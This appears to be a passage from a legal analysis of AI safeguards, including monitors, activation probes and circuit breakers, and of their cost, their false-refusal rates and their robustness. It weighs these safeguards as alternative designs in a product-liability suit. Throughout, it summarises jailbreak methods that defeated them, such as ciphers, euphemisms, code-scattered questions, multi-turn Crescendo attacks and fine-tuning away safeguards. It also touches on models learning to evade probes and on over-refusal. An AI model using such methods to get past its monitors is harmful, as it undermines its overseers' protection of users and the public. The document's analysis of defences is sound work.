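Refusal training and constitutional training change the model itself, and a persistent attacker can often get around both. A monitor works separately, so developers can loosen it for a trusted customer and replace it after somebody defeats it. It can also compensate for a lapse in training, as it did with the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested. However, a monitor adds to the cost of every exchange and sometimes blocks harmless ones.

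### How a developer trains a monitor

A developer can build a crude monitor in an afternoon by asking a general-purpose language model whether each exchange looks dangerous, but this means paying for a second large model, and the results are mediocre. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first constitutional classifiers, for which Anthropic trained smaller, specialised models.

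The researchers began by listing forbidden and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list included producing restricted chemicals and getting around export controls, while the permitted list included school chemistry, common medicines and cooking. A language model with no safety training wrote requests and answers on all these subjects. Software created more examples by translating these, rewording them and disguising them as known jailbreaks. The researchers added ordinary requests from contractors and trained the classifiers to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. Including the permitted list improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because the classifiers learned to recognize requests that are close to harmful but still safe. To cover a new danger, a developer can rewrite the lists and generate new examples, which is much faster than collecting them by hand.

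The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's input before the model answered, and the other read only the output. Chatbots display their answers as they write them, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. After each token it estimates the probability p that the complete answer will be harmful. The service cuts the answer off as soon as

p > τ

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses.

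Some harmful detail can reach the user before the monitor stops the response. This happened in 117 of 10,000 attacks in one test. A software bug did more damage in another test, where the service kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output. A company with a good monitor can therefore still be negligent in how it connects the monitor to its service.

### What the threshold decides

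Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) measured this trade-off for a hacking monitor at Reflection AI. The monitor caught 65.0% of harmful passages when the threshold was set to flag at most 1% of a difficult set of harmless conversations, and 93.1% when the limit was raised to 5%. Ordinary programmers would notice little difference, because the two settings flagged only 0.09% and 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions.

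The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let M be the harm from missing a dangerous exchange and F the harm from blocking an innocent one. If the monitor's probabilities are accurate, blocking is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

The Hand formula, applied to each exchange, gives the probability of harm at which the service should block. That threshold is 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% if the two are equally bad.

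Developers make this choice, though they usually express it differently. Sharma and colleagues capped false alarms, for example allowing an increase of no more than half a percentage point on longer everyday conversations, and then caught as many attacks as they could within those limits. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) gave each type of error a weight: 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about hacking. A one-point rise in false alarms on ordinary requests therefore counted as much as a ten-point rise in missed attacks. Attacks are a tiny share of traffic, which makes this weighting easier to defend.

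Records of these choices would help a plaintiff, who could propose the developer's own monitor with a stricter threshold as her alternative design. The developer would not have needed to build anything new, so the dispute would be about how many attacks the stricter threshold would have stopped and how many harmless users it would have blocked.

### Anthropic's first system

Sharma and colleagues tested 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks about chemical weapons on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With only the model's own training as a defense, 86% of them succeeded. With the classifiers, 4.4% did, according to Anthropic's announcement. The result is more convincing because some of the attacks used techniques missing from the training data.

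The researchers kept only prompts that worked on a model with no safety training, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often real attackers succeed. In a sample of human testers' prompts, about 14% succeeded against a model with safety training but no classifiers, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant.

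The team estimated the 23.7% compute overhead from Anthropic's prices. An average exchange had about 19,300 input tokens and 607 output tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list prices at the time were $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so each exchange cost about 6.7 cents. The classifiers, built on the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, added about 1.6 cents, nearly all of it for reading the long input. For a service where people type 200 tokens and get 600 back, the same calculation gives an overhead of about 7%. A developer that cites cost as a reason not to use classifiers should therefore have to show how long the inputs and outputs are on its own service.

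Anthropic also offered rewards of up to $15,000 each to people who tried to break the system. In the first programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a single jailbreak that got all ten answered, even when answers needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype they attacked refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it too impractical to deploy.

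The classifiers did less well in a public demonstration in February 2025. Over a week, 339 people who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody answered all eight in the first five days, but four entrants had by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful attackers used ciphers, role play and harmless words in place of chemical names. Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack because participants got instant grades and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. Both points are fair, though a real attacker could also take longer than a week.

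An imperfect monitor can still greatly reduce the risk from a project with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who has a 95% chance of completing each step with an unguarded model. With the classifiers, they suppose, he gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, which lowers his chance per step to

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

If the attacker can't retry and the steps are independent, his chance of completing 50 steps falls from 7.7% to about 0.0002%. Under the same assumptions, his chance of causing a harm that takes one step falls only from 95% to 77%. Real attackers can retry, so the 0.0002% figure is far too optimistic. Jane Doe's case is closer to the one-step example, because a single picture was enough to injure her.

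### The 2026 redesign

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the first system. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and have the model reassemble them. They could also tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that its answer looked harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues addressed both by replacing the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that produced it. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model also had to read the answers.

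They reduced the cost with a two-stage cascade. A cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, and the first passes on a fraction f, then

total cost = c₁ + f × c₂

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and sent about 10% of traffic on to it, so together they used about 43% (0.33 + 0.10) of the compute needed to run the second on everything. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't block the user, so the developer can set a very low threshold for flagging there.

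The final version uses an activation probe as the first stage. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers. The probe joins these into one list h, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has already computed h, so the probe needs only the multiplication and addition. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, that takes

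2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many as the probe. The live probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. With the first stage's compute (c₁) close to zero, the cascade uses about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic, down from 43%. This matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

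Training a probe to score an unfinished answer takes some care because the label covers the whole exchange. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving low scores to the harmless opening of a harmful conversation. Cunningham and colleagues solved this by weighting the highest-scoring tokens more heavily. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger an alarm.

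The second stage combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's, weighted 55 to 45. The two work better together because they make different mistakes. An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that simple probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

For each version, Cunningham and colleagues counted serious failures in testing. These were attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

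| System | Compute overhead (older system = 100%) | Serious failures in testing | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

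The 3.5% is a share of the older system's overhead, not of the compute needed to run the model. If the older system added 23.7% to that compute, the new one adds 3.5% of 23.7%, or about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* rounds this to about 1%.

The older generation also has two refusal figures. The 0.38 points came from a sample of 5,000 conversations in the 2025 study. The 0.073% is the live refusal rate of a later version of that design, with different classifiers and thresholds, in its first week of use. The final system cut refusals by 87% relative to 0.38%, which is Anthropic's figure, but by only 32% relative to 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused even less. All of these rates are low enough that a large developer would find it hard to argue that false refusals are a serious problem, at least for its average user.

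### Whether the new system is harder to break

The final system had one serious failure in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average. If failures are rare and independent, the chance of seeing one or none is

e^−3.7 × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

A system no better than the old one would therefore do this well about 12% of the time. Most scientists would not accept that as proof of an improvement, but the result still favours the new system under the civil court standard of "more likely than not".

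All three newer systems read the question along with the answer, so their results can be pooled, which strengthens the case. Together they had 8 serious failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. Even allowing for uncertainty in the old rate, chance alone would produce a gap that large slightly less than 5% of the time. This result supports the exchange classifier more than it supports the probe.

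These calculations treat the tests as alike, but for the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. The extra help should have made failures easier to find, so the improvement may be larger than it looks. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and one persistent attacker can make thousands of attempts, which are not independent.

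The bounty programme also missed some universal jailbreaks. Nobody in it found one that got fully detailed answers from the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody found one for the final version in 1,736 hours of testing, but a month after the paper came out, the UK's AI Security Institute announced its automated jailbreaking technique. On the four-step scale, the final system reached step 3 for the amount of effort spent on it in the bounty programme. That is enough to stop nearly all ordinary users and most amateurs, but a plaintiff injured by a well-equipped attacker would have trouble proving that the system would have stopped the attacker.

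### Monitors at Google, OpenAI and Reflection AI

Google uses probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with hacking. Kramár and colleagues tested many probe designs and found that the details matter a lot.

| Monitor | Missed attacks in very long prompts | Missed attacks spread over several turns | Missed disguised attacks written by an AI | False alarms on ordinary short prompts |
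|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over the whole prompt | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% | 1.05% |
| Probe that the team selected | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% | 0.3% |

The averaging probe missed nearly all of the attacks in long prompts because one harmful sentence barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The selected probe, which takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, missed 3% of them. Both are activation probes for the same task, so an expert witness who says only that Google uses probes has not yet described an alternative design.

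Google's best arrangement was again a cascade. The probe decided the clear cases and sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together they made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against adaptive attacks. Anthropic is more hopeful and argues that internal states are harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's answers. The results for disguised attacks in the table suggest that internal states are still not very hard to manipulate, at least for hacking, where dangerous and legitimate requests look much alike.

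Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's biology monitor as a fast first stage that checks whether an exchange is about biology, followed by a more compute-intensive stage that judges the exchanges that are. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers and automated investigators to monitor its models' reasoning and tool use, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

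Alfano and colleagues built Reflection AI's probe for agents, which may work for hours and do something harmful halfway through. They labelled each passage of a conversation separately so that the probe could flag a harmful request without also flagging the model's refusal. They also replayed attacks that an automated attacker from Gray Swan had made on the company's model. When they counted an attack as successful only if the probe also missed it, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never been run against the probe, so this result doesn't show that the probe can withstand an adaptive attack.

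Three of the largest developers monitor exchanges in routine use, and Anthropic and Google arrived at nearly the same cascade of monitors. A large company that hosts its own model would now need a very good reason not to monitor for weapons and serious hacking. Having a monitor somewhere in the product is not enough, though. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro six months after Google described its probes, although FAR.AI tested several dangers and Google's published probes cover only hacking.

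### What a small company can buy

A small company that builds on another developer's hosted model usually gets that developer's monitor with it, but the monitor covers only the dangers the developer chose. The company can't add a probe because it has no access to the model's internal states, but it can run a separate monitor on the text.

Several classifiers are free to download. In 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a small language model that labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe according to a list of categories. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a policy written by the company using it and reasons about whether an exchange breaks that policy before giving a verdict. The company can therefore change its rules without training anything. The smaller of the two versions uses about 3.6 billion weights for each token. If it guards a model that uses 23 billion,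 as Reflection's does, reading the text adds about 16% to the computation, and the reasoning adds more. A company can reduce this by checking only the exchanges flagged by a filter that needs little computation.

Ready-made general-purpose models are less accurate than a specialist monitor in some settings and about as accurate in others. Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with three such models instructed to look for hacking. At the looser threshold, the general-purpose models caught between 52.0% and 72.7% of harmful passages, while the probe caught 93.1%. The probe had an advantage because the same labelling process produced both its training data and the test. On single requests from a public benchmark at the stricter threshold, one of the general-purpose models, Kimi K3, caught 57.6% with a false alarm rate of 0.13%, while the probe caught 67.6% with a rate of 2.00%.

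A company that runs an open model on its own machines can also train a probe. Alfano and colleagues provide instructions for adding theirs to vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for serving language models. They report that running the probe on a fifth graphics processor, added to a service that used four, reduced total output by only 0.6%, but output per processor then falls by about a fifth. A small company would probably prefer to have the probe share one of the four, which reduced output by 4.8% with 64 users and lengthened the wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

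Getting enough training data is harder. Reflection trained its probe on more than 50,000 conversations with about a million labelled passages, and accuracy was still improving when all the data had been used. Few small companies could collect that much. They can afford a monitor that stops undisguised harmful requests, and a court could reasonably expect one if the product exposes people to serious harm. It would be much harder to fault them for failing to match Anthropic's results against skilled attackers, since Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the filters they tested.

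### Narrow coverage and blocked researchers

These monitors catch only what they are trained to catch. Sharma and colleagues note that their chemical-weapons classifiers would not flag someone planning a bank robbery. Jane Doe would need a monitor for sexual images of real people, one that can process pictures and has its own rules and examples. The published results help her show that the approach is practical and affordable, but someone would still have to test it on this kind of harm.

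When a monitor wrongly flags questions about the subject it covers, it mostly affects people who work in that field. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from a general knowledge exam, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of research-level questions. In a sample of real chemistry conversations, they blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes.

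Anthropic has responded by selling the same model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes Fable as the version for general use, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. When Anthropic launched the first Fable in June, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, which inconveniences users less than a refusal when a request is flagged by mistake.

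This arrangement weakens the common defence that a monitor would have made the product useless to legitimate experts. Anthropic's practice suggests that a developer could have vetted those experts and given them a separate version. A plaintiff could cite it as evidence that the drawbacks of a strict monitor are avoidable, at least for a company large enough to run an application process. But vetting creates its own risks. If a company approves the wrong customer, or an approved customer's account is easy to steal, anyone injured as a result would probably do better to sue in negligence, as in Ramakrishnan's examples of human review. Independent researchers, students and small foreign laboratories may also find it hard to qualify, so vetting may not restore all of the lost benefit.

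### Privacy

A monitor processes everything, including what people tell a chatbot about their health, marriages and legal troubles. Jurors can count this intrusion among a design's disadvantages, but its size depends on what happens after an alarm. It is very small if the classifier blocks the answer and keeps no record, but large if the classifier sends the conversation to an employee or the police. Innocent users suffer most of that intrusion through false alarms, because they are so much more common.

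Building the monitor can also involve private conversations. More than half of the conversations in Reflection's training set came from real use of its systems, and Google used live traffic after removing personal information. Sharma and colleagues avoided the problem in training by generating harmful examples and getting harmless ones from contractors. A developer therefore can't easily claim that privacy made a monitor impossible to build. Privacy is harder to reconcile with checking the monitor later, because a company that has promised its customers to keep no records can't have staff read unflagged conversations to find what the monitor missed.

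### Translating a model's internal activity into text

A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect. It may also fail if the model learns to avoid detection. Alfano and colleagues leave that possibility open, and *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a review of recent research, notes that neither Anthropic's paper nor Google's addresses it. Both papers concern misuse by users rather than misbehavior by the model itself.

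Anthropic's interpretability team is developing tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Such a tool could reveal a danger that nobody had thought to train a probe for. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on these tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A competitor could therefore reasonably leave them out for now. Using one instead of an ordinary classifier would be harder to justify.

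## Circuit breakers

Developers use a circuit breaker to make a model unable to finish a harmful answer. By contrast, a monitor has to recognise a harmful answer before it can block it, and refusal training mostly affects how an answer begins. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argues that people can ask for a nerve gas recipe in endless ways, but the recipe itself varies much less. If every jailbreak leads the model through similar internal states before it produces the recipe, a developer can disrupt those states without knowing which jailbreak an attacker will use. Later research has cast doubt on whether the states are similar across jailbreaks.

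### Representation rerouting

Their main technique, representation rerouting, needs two sets of text, a harmful set and a retain set. For the harmful set, the researchers had a language model with no safety training write dangerous requests and answers. They removed any that closely resembled the HarmBench requests they planned to test on. Llama 3 already refused many such requests, and a refusal doesn't produce the internal states of a harmful answer, so for that model they removed requests and kept the harmful answers. The retain set contains text the model should handle as before: ordinary conversations, the alarming but harmless requests from XSTest and, for Llama 3, examples of proper refusals.

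Training compares a frozen copy of the model with a copy that changes. Let h be the frozen copy's internal state on a harmful passage and h′ the changing copy's state on the same passage. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

L_harm = max(0, cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (|h| |h′|)

The cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a harmless passage, with states g and g′, the loss is the distance between them:

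L_retain = |g − g′|

The total loss at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T) × L_harm + α(t/2T) × L_retain

For Llama 3, α was 10 and T was 150. The multiplier on the harmful loss therefore falls from 10 to 5 during training, while the one on the harmless loss rises from 0 to 5. Early training mostly disrupts harmful states, and later training increasingly repairs any damage to harmless ones.

A real state in this version of Llama 3 has 4,096 numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose that halfway through training a harmful state has moved from (3, 4) to (4, 3), and a harmless one from (2, 1) to (2.3, 1.4). The cosine is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 and the distance is 0.5. The multipliers are then 7.5 and 2.5, so the total loss is

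7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 8.45

Suppose that by the end the harmful state has turned to (4, −3) and the harmless one has moved back to (2.03, 1.04). The cosine is now (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, the distance is 0.05, and the total loss is 5 × 0 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. The model's later layers can't make much use of a state like (4, −3), so the model tends to produce gibberish or a refusal.

The example also suggests where the method could go wrong. If a nurse's question about an overdose produced the state (3.1, 3.9), training would have to preserve that state while rotating the nearby state (3, 4) by 90 degrees.

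### The results of 2024

Zou and colleagues tested two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The table gives the attack success rates they reported for some of these tests.

| Test | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0% |
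| Prompts that another model keeps rewriting | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Automated search using the model's weights | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Attacker supplies the answer's opening words | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Attacker alters internal states | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Attacks that supply the opening words of a response or alter internal states showed how shallow refusal training was in the models of that time. Circuit breakers greatly reduced the success of these attacks.

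General ability hardly changed. On MT-Bench, which grades conversation out of ten, Llama 3 fell from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral from 7.60 to 7.53. The average over six other benchmarks fell by half a point for Llama 3 and stayed level for Mistral, although both lost about two points on HellaSwag, one of the six. By comparison, a version of Mistral trained to resist one attack dropped to 6.00 on MT-Bench.

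The researchers also tested the method on an agent and on a model that takes images as input. When an attacker forced the agent to begin its answer with a harmful action, it complied 82% of the time without circuit breakers and 14% with them. Attacks on the image-reading model using doctored images succeeded 91% of the time without circuit breakers and 14.3% with them. That model produces only text, so the result would be of limited use to Jane Doe, whose complaint is about a system that generates images.

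The researchers' company, Gray Swan, combined circuit breakers with other controls in a version of Llama 3 called Cygnet. Cygnet gave no harmful answers in nine of the ten tests.

### Harmless questions and gibberish

Zou and colleagues measured false refusals on 500 harmless requests from WildChat. Llama 3 refused 11 of them (2.2%) without circuit breakers and 31 (6.2%) with them. For comparison, Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6%.

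The increase was much larger on harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 post by Thompson and Sklar of Confirm Labs, reported that refusals of such requests on the OR-Bench benchmark rose from 4% to 38.5%. The circuit-breaker model refused a user who had Covid, could barely breathe and asked for help getting treatment "without breaking the law". The XSTest benchmark might have shown a smaller increase, but it wasn't a fair test because it was part of the retain set.

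Online commenters on *Breaking Circuit Breakers* disagreed about how much this matters. One saw little harm in refusing requests with suspicious wording. Another replied that part of the gain in security may come simply from a stricter threshold for refusal. But the model also refused French translations of harmful requests, so it was doing more than matching words.

Another drawback of circuit breakers is that they can make a model produce gibberish. Testers at the data company Scale AI, who later attacked the circuit-breaker model, complained that one incoherent answer spoiled the rest of the conversation. One recalled that a question about what doctors do could trigger gibberish as soon as the answer mentioned disease. Zou and colleagues suggest detecting when the circuit breaker has acted and showing a proper message, which would limit the problem. Without that, a user with a medical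 question might get nonsense, and a jury could count this as a disadvantage of the design.

### Longer conversations

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single exchanges. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers from Scale AI talk to the models in an ordinary chat window for as many turns as they liked. Up to three testers tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, and each tester had 30 minutes per attempt.

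| Model attacked (all based on Llama 3 8B) | Human testers | Automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% in the inventors' own tests |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA, which trains refusals later in the answer | 87.9% | 68.3% |

The automated results independently support the original claims, because none of the six attacks succeeded against circuit breakers more than 5.4% of the time. The human results are much worse for the defense. Testers who succeeded against the circuit-breaker model needed 13.9 minutes on average, without access to its internal states.

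Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns too directly, because human and automated attackers worked under different limits. Circuit breakers still held up better against human attackers than the other three defences did. But the results don't include an unprotected Llama 3, so we can't tell from them how many otherwise successful attacks the circuit breakers prevented.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft automated Crescendo, an attack that approaches a forbidden subject through a series of innocent-looking questions. It succeeded 54.2% of the time against the circuit-breaker model, only slightly less often than against ordinary Llama 3.

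To find out why, they trained a small classifier to distinguish the model's internal states on harmful and harmless single exchanges, and it was 99.9% accurate. They then took the harmful answers from five successful Crescendo conversations and had the model read each answer repeatedly, each time preceded by more of the conversation that had led to it. As the preceding conversation grew, the classifier generally labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful, so the same words produced different internal states depending on what came before.

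That finding contradicts Zou and colleagues' central assumption that the states behind a harmful answer don't depend on the attack. Five conversations with one small model are limited evidence, but they are consistent with what Scale AI's testers found. The obvious remedy is to add long conversations to the harmful set. Bullwinkel and colleagues also mention two 2025 variants that change the loss formulas, one by Yousefpour and colleagues and one by Lu and colleagues. An expert witness who proposes a variant would need test results for that variant, because the evidence for the 2024 method may not apply to it.

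### Stronger attackers

Schwinn and Geisler had already challenged the original results in 2024 by reassessing an attack that changes the numbers representing the input instead of the words. Zou and colleagues had measured its success rate at 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3. With a few improvements to the attack, Schwinn and Geisler reached 100% on both models, and they checked samples of the answers by hand.

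Zou and colleagues had called this kind of attack unrealistically strong. That is a good answer for a hosted chatbot, whose customers can send only text and pictures, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the attack.

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench using text alone. They grouped circuit breakers with defences trained on earlier attacks, which isn't quite accurate, since the harmful training set consists of dangerous content rather than jailbreaks. That difference makes the result worse for the method, which was supposed to generalise because its training didn't depend on known attacks.

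### Raising the attacker's costs

A safeguard that eventually fails can still stop people who give up early. One participant in the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* argued that researchers should measure how much harder the attacker has to work, and said he would consider a fourfold increase in attempts a very strong result. Hughes, who has studied attacks that send many variations of a request, reports some evidence that circuit breakers make the attacker's success rate grow more slowly with the number of attempts, in addition to lowering it at the start.

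In the 2024 tests, automated search succeeded 44.5% of the time against ordinary Llama 3 and 2.5% of the time against Llama 3 with circuit breakers. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, circuit breakers would raise the average number of attempts an attacker needs from about 2 to 40. The real increase is uncertain because those percentages describe many different requests, not repeated attempts at one. Still, many casual users would stop long before the fortieth attempt, and a hosted service could suspend an account that kept triggering alarms.

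By the same calculation, an attacker using Crescendo would need fewer than two attempts on average. Another participant noted that somebody had jailbroken Cygnet within three hours. The argument that circuit breakers make attacks take too much effort is therefore strong for crude attacks but weak for patient conversation, which requires no technical skill.

### What developers disclose

xAI, the company Doe is suing, has mentioned circuit breakers in public. In a draft risk framework from February, xAI (2025) listed them among the safeguards it "may potentially utilize" in future models, and cited Zou and colleagues. In August, xAI (2025) listed safety training, system prompts and filters, but no circuit breakers. The framework that took effect in June 2026 names the same three kinds of safeguard (xAI (2026) calls its list what it will "continue to design and deploy").

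These documents don't show whether Grok has ever used circuit breakers. The draft described them only as a possibility, and a company can use a technique without disclosing it. Doe's lawyers could demand the training records before trial. The draft helps her show that xAI knew about circuit breakers eleven months before she sued. It doesn't show that they would have worked on images, and it discussed them as a safeguard against weapons and mass violence.

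Gray Swan offered Cygnet to the public through a chat site and an API in 2024, which shows that a company could put circuit breakers into a working service. But Gray Swan was the inventors' own company, and use by one company is well short of routine use by several developers.

### Applying the Texas definition

A plaintiff must show that a safer design was technologically and economically feasible, and this is the easiest requirement to meet, at least for models sold after the code was released in mid-2024. Training took 20 minutes on one data-centre chip, which would cost less than a dollar if the chip rented for $2 an hour. The finished model needs no extra computation to run. Larger models would cost more to train, and proper testing would add to the cost, but a large developer couldn't credibly claim that the method was unaffordable.

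It is less clear whether circuit breakers would substantially impair the product's utility. The benchmark scores favour the plaintiff, while the 38.5% refusal rate on OR-Bench and the gibberish outputs favour the defendant, especially if the product answers medical or legal questions. Both sides would rely on results from small models from 2024. A better retain set might fix much of the problem, but the plaintiff would have to prove that.

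The hardest part is proving that circuit breakers would have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk. If an ordinary user caused the harm with a plain request to a poorly protected model, Mistral's fall from 57.8% to 4.9% is strong evidence. If the model already had good refusal training, circuit breakers would have helped less. Claude Fable 5.1 with its app instructions gives unsafe answers to about 0.5% of the plain harmful requests in Anthropic's tests, so a circuit breaker could lower that rate by at most about half a percentage point. If the user worked toward the harmful answer over a long conversation, the Microsoft results suggest circuit breakers would probably have made little difference.

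A developer might also have a substitute for rerouting. Zou and colleagues compared rerouting with activation probes that stopped the answer when they detected harmful states, setting both methods to refuse about equally often on WildChat. Across five tests on Llama 3, attacks succeeded an average of 3.1% of the time with rerouting, 6.8% with the better probe, and 32.6% with no protection. The attackers didn't know about the probe, which makes its result look better than it would if they had. A defendant that used a probe could still argue that the probe provided most of the benefit of rerouting and that its threshold could be adjusted without retraining the model.

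In California, gaps in this evidence could hurt the developer, but one with good refusal training and a tested monitor could still reasonably explain why it left circuit breakers out. Circuit breakers have reached step 2 of the maturity scale for single requests, and adaptive attacks have kept them from step 3. A developer with neither refusal training nor a monitor would have no such explanation, but a plaintiff would do better to propose one of those methods instead.

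Circuit breakers are more worth considering when a company releases a model's weights, because the circuit breaker is released with them and a monitor isn't. But anyone who downloads the model can attack it as Schwinn and Geisler did, or retrain it.

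## Safeguards for models with downloadable weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, suspend a user or correct a fault. Ramakrishnan therefore describes publishing the weights as irreversibly giving the world everything the model can do, including abilities that someone may only later bring out by retraining it. The loss of control matters even if nobody misuses the model. When a hosted chatbot turns out to encourage suicidal users, its developer can change its behaviour or direct those users to help, but can do neither for copies people have already downloaded.

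A plaintiff injured by a downloaded model has fewer alternative designs to propose. She also has to show that the design she proposes would still have been working in the copy that injured her.

### What retraining removes

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. It takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to build the model, and it changes the weights in small steps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo the protections that developers add to a finished model. To explain this, it cites work by Jain and colleagues suggesting that fine-tuning usually leaves the model's abilities in place under a thin "wrapper", so a little more training can bring them back.

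Removing safeguards is cheap even for a leading model. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) says that a few thousand dollars of computing can strip them from the newest model of the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the estimate was $4,400 and that the refusal rate fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

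Attackers may not even need to retrain that model, GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, and compared an open model with a guarded service, but a criminal choosing between the two would make the same comparison.

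People can also remove safeguards by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breakers quickly stopped working. A company that adapts a model to its own support tickets could do the same without noticing.

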